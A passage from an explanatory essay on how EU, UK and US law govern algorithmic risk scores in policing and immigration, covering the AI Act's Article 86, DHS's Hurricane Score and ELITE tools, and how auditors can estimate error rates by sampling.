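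This ban would probably not have covered HART if an EU police force had used it, because HART scored people already under arrest and an officer made the decision. It might also not cover a tool that predicts whether an immigrant will miss appointments, since missing an appointment is often not a crime. The ban therefore covers the crudest systems, while most of the tools in this debate fall under the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI.

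Those rules include a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's official text of *Article 86*, a person can demand one if an organization makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article itself does not exempt the police, but EU or national law can make exceptions, and governments seem likely to make them for policing.

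This right is broader than the one in CK's case in one respect, because it applies even when an official makes the final decision. It is narrower in another, because describing the system's role and the main elements of the decision doesn't require explaining the system's output. A police force could tell a driver that software flagged the car and that an officer stopped it because of the flag and the late hour, without saying why the software flagged it. Many of the drivers stopped on Border Patrol tips never learned even that much, and a European driver would first have to know to ask for an explanation.

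The EU changed the AI Act's deadlines in July 2026 with an amending law known as the digital omnibus. The main delay moved the requirements for high-risk systems such as those in policing from August 2026 to December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The amended text also gives public authorities more time to bring systems they already have into compliance (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

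| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone |
| August 2, 2026 | The Act in general, apparently including Article 86 |
| December 2, 2027 | The rules for high-risk systems used in policing and migration |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for public authorities' older high-risk systems |
| December 31, 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of the EU's large border and security databases |

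Article 86 seems to have applied since August 2026, because Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text, does not list it among the delayed provisions. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. A person who asked for an explanation today might therefore be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. The wait could last until 2030 for software that a police force installs before December 2027 and doesn't substantially redesign.

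The ban has been enforceable since August 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's introduction to the same series, reported in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. That could mean that police forces are complying, or that nobody has checked whether they are.

The United Kingdom is outside these rules, and its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed a general restriction on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. People can normally find out about a significant automated decision, respond to it and ask for a human to intervene. Police can withhold these safeguards when they would, for example, prejudice an investigation, but a human then has to reconsider the decision.

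### "High-impact" systems in the United States

American federal law has no general equivalent of Article 86. The main rules for federal agencies come from M-25-21, a memo that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It asks the most of "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for significant decisions. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists what an agency must do for them:

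- test the system before using it and assess its likely impact
- monitor it for harm and provide a fail-safe
- train its operators and collect feedback from users
- offer a consistent way to appeal

OMB told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these standards by April 3, 2026.

Nothing on this list requires an agency to explain a score to the person who received it. The memo is closer to the position of Coglianese and Lehr, who would have agencies prove that a tool works instead of explaining each result. This is a reasonable priority for a model that sums thousands of weak signals, because it can be tested completely even when a complete explanation of its scores isn't possible.

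The memo's weakness is that each agency decides which of its own systems the standards cover. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported 238 AI uses for 2025, and Nextgov counts 86 of them in law enforcement, mostly at CBP and ICE. The memo presumes that certain law enforcement uses are high-impact, but officials can decide otherwise, and those uses then don't have to meet the standards. According to FedScoop, DHS classed 51 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46 that the memo presumes to be high-impact.

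DHS usually justifies these exemptions by arguing that the software only supports a decision, and it made the same argument under the Biden administration's similar category of "rights-impacting" AI. According to Just Security, DHS exempted a border surveillance tool because an agent reviews its output, although the tool's purpose was to start the process of finding and detaining people.

DHS published an updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. CBP had downgraded the risk level of an identity-checking app for travelers without giving a reason, and had deleted its earlier account of how it managed the app's risks. ICE had moved a license plate tool, in use since September 2025, back to "pilot" status. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum standards, and ICE removed the tool's entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". Tom Bowman of the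 Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that DHS provides less documentation on a system when it decides the system is less risky than it first thought.

### The Hurricane Score

One of the systems that DHS did class as high-impact was a score for immigrants whom ICE supervises in the community while their cases continue. ICE began using it in February 2019. DHS's *Hurricane Score*, its entry in the AI inventory, describes how it worked:

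1. During a periodic case review, an officer or analyst entered information that ICE already had about the person, including details of their supervision and what they had done while under it.
2. The model compared this with patterns in closed cases, in which ICE knew who had absconded.
3. It produced a score from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the highest estimated risk of absconding.
4. The officer considered the score along with other factors, and decided whether to keep, tighten or relax the supervision and any tracking technology.

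DHS calls the model "quasi-binomial", a term that normally refers to a variant of logistic regression. If DHS is using the term in that sense, the model was a weighted sum in log-odds, like the Allegheny County tool, and might well have been short enough to print on a page. DHS lists sex and age as demographic variables but does not publish the weights. Secrecy therefore made the model opaque to the people ICE scored, as it did with the Risk Classification Assessment. It is unclear whether the model's scale would also have made it opaque.

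Suppose a woman under supervision missed a check-in because she was in the hospital, her score rose from 2 to 4, and an officer put her on an ankle monitor. She could tell the officer about the hospital. But to argue that the score was unreliable, she would need to know what share of people with a 4 absconded, and DHS's entry does not include that figure. If only 10% did, the officer should probably have given the score little weight.

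She also could not appeal. In the field for an appeal process, DHS selected an answer stating that "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" precludes one. DHS did not specify in the entry which of these applied. Congress would have to change a statute that forbids appeals, while an operational limitation might only mean that ICE has too few staff. DHS also marked a fail-safe as "not applicable", and the independent review it reported came from a chief AI officer inside the government.

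DHS states that the score was only one of many factors and that officers made individual assessments. It also acknowledges that an inaccurate score could lead to supervision that is too strict or too lenient if officers give it too much weight. The only good way to tell whether officers relied on it too heavily is to compare their decisions with and without the score. Such reliance is a real possibility, because officers' decisions changed when ICE changed its detention software's recommendations in 2017.

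The July 2026 inventory listed the Hurricane Score as retired. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop she guessed that it hadn't helped ICE in the way the agency intended. Officers used the scores for seven years to choose how to supervise people, and retiring the model doesn't undo those decisions. It may also make them harder to challenge, unless ICE keeps a working copy.

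### ELITE

The Hurricane Score had to go through testing and an impact assessment, but DHS exempted ELITE, which Palantir built for ICE, from those requirements. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a modest tool that went into operation in June 2025. Commercial language models extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records and put the addresses into a standard format. Officers then review the resulting leads and decide which to act on.

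DHS says the exemption applies because ELITE's outputs are limited to addresses, which are not a principal basis for any significant decision, and because officers check the outputs against their source before acting.

Other accounts describe a much more powerful tool. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) compares DHS's description with internal ICE materials that 404 Media obtained. According to those materials, ELITE can fill a map with potential deportation targets, assemble a dossier on each person, and assign a confidence score to their current address. Later reporting and sworn testimony from officers indicate that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas, where the agency believes many people with some connection to immigration live close together.

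The two accounts may not completely contradict each other. DHS might be describing only the part of ELITE that uses a language model, while ordinary software draws the map and calculates the confidence score. If so, the classification depends on the technology used, even though the effect on people is the same whichever component put their street on the map.

Human review works better for checking an address than for choosing an area. An officer can compare an extracted address with the warrant and catch a mistake in seconds, so DHS's argument about human review is convincing for that use. But if officers choose a neighborhood because the map shows many targets there, they will also meet people who were never on the map, and no document exists that an officer could use to check the choice of those people. If a man stopped there asked why officers had come, an honest answer would include the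 concentration of targets on the map.

DHS's exemption and its treatment of the Hurricane Score both rest on officers' judgment. DHS says officers consider each system's output along with other information, yet it classed one system as high-impact and the other as not. The label seems to depend more on how narrowly an agency describes its tool than on a fixed test.

Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can challenge the classification. They suggest that an older law, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, might offer more recourse. It requires agencies that run certain record-matching programs to notify people and let them verify the information before taking action against them. ELITE reportedly combines ICE's records with addresses from the federal health department, but the public record doesn't show whether this counts as a matching program under the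 Act. If it does, someone could correct a wrong address before officers went there, without needing to know anything about language models.

### Checking a system without understanding it

People can check some parts of a system, such as whether an address is correct, without understanding how it reaches its results. An inspector can answer many larger questions the same way, including whether the model in use is the version the agency tested, whether officers ever reject its flags, and whether four databases contain copies of the same arrest record.

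In Europe, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from whoever processes the data. According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the amended AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents about a system from the authority that supervises it. That authority must obtain them from the developer or the agency if necessary. Both kinds of body are outside the police force they inspect, whereas the reviews DHS reports for its own systems come mostly from within the government.

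Courts can check an explanation by comparing it with what happened. In CK's case, the judges in Vienna could see, without understanding the credit model, that a very good rating did not fit a refusal. Journalists have worked in a similar way. 404 Media reported the contents of ICE's internal materials on ELITE, which allowed others to compare them with DHS's description, and FedScoop found the deleted safeguards by comparing two inventories. These methods reveal contradictions, but they can't establish how often a score is wrong.

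Checking a classifier requires comparing its scores with outcomes, and outsiders seldom have the data to do this. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that only 16% of the systems DHS had obtained from contractors came with information about their performance, and that DHS reported complete or widely available internal documentation for only 19% of all projects.

The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The investigation also found that OxRec relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and risked discriminating. The Ministry of Justice and Security told the service to fix OxRec or stop using it.

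If the error rate was the same all year, about 11,000 OxRec assessments a year were wrong. The reported figure does not separate people rated too dangerous from people rated too safe, and the two mistakes harm different people. It was still enough for a minister to act on, and obtaining it did not require anyone to explain individual scores.

An auditor doesn't need to examine all 44,000 cases. With a random sample, the margin of error (at 95% confidence) is roughly:

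margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of wrong results in the sample and n is the number of cases in it. If an auditor checks 400 cases and finds 100 wrong, the margin is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 21% and 29%. The formula does not include the number of signals, so testing a model with 50,000 signals takes no more cases than testing one with five. This makes checking a sample the best available check on opacity of scale.

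The auditor needs a reliable way to tell which results are wrong, which is difficult when a high score leads to detention, because detention prevents the predicted outcome. Discrimination also takes more cases to detect than overall error. If a minority group makes up a tenth of a 400-case sample, the auditor has only 40 cases from it, and a measured error rate of 25% would have a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take 400 cases from the group, or about 4,000 in all.

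A person can learn little about their own score from even a precise error rate. Suppose half of the 400 people have outdated records, and the model misjudges 100 of them but nobody whose record is current. The overall error rate is 25%, but the chance of being misjudged is 50% for someone with an outdated record and zero for someone with a current one, so the overall figure alone would mislead both.

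The auditor could report separate rates for narrower groups, such as men under 25 with one conviction and an outdated record. This helps, but narrower groups contain fewer people, so the margin of error grows. The traveler's file has 200 signals, and there may be nobody else with the same combination, so an error rate for people exactly like him might have to be calculated from his case alone.

An audit can still help individuals if it identifies a specific fault. If the fault is outdated data, the agency can update the records, run every file through the model again, and see whose result changes. Those people could then get a new decision, although none of them had known to ask for one. Rerunning the model would not identify a man whose score is wrong for a reason that no database records, such as a job that explains his late drives.
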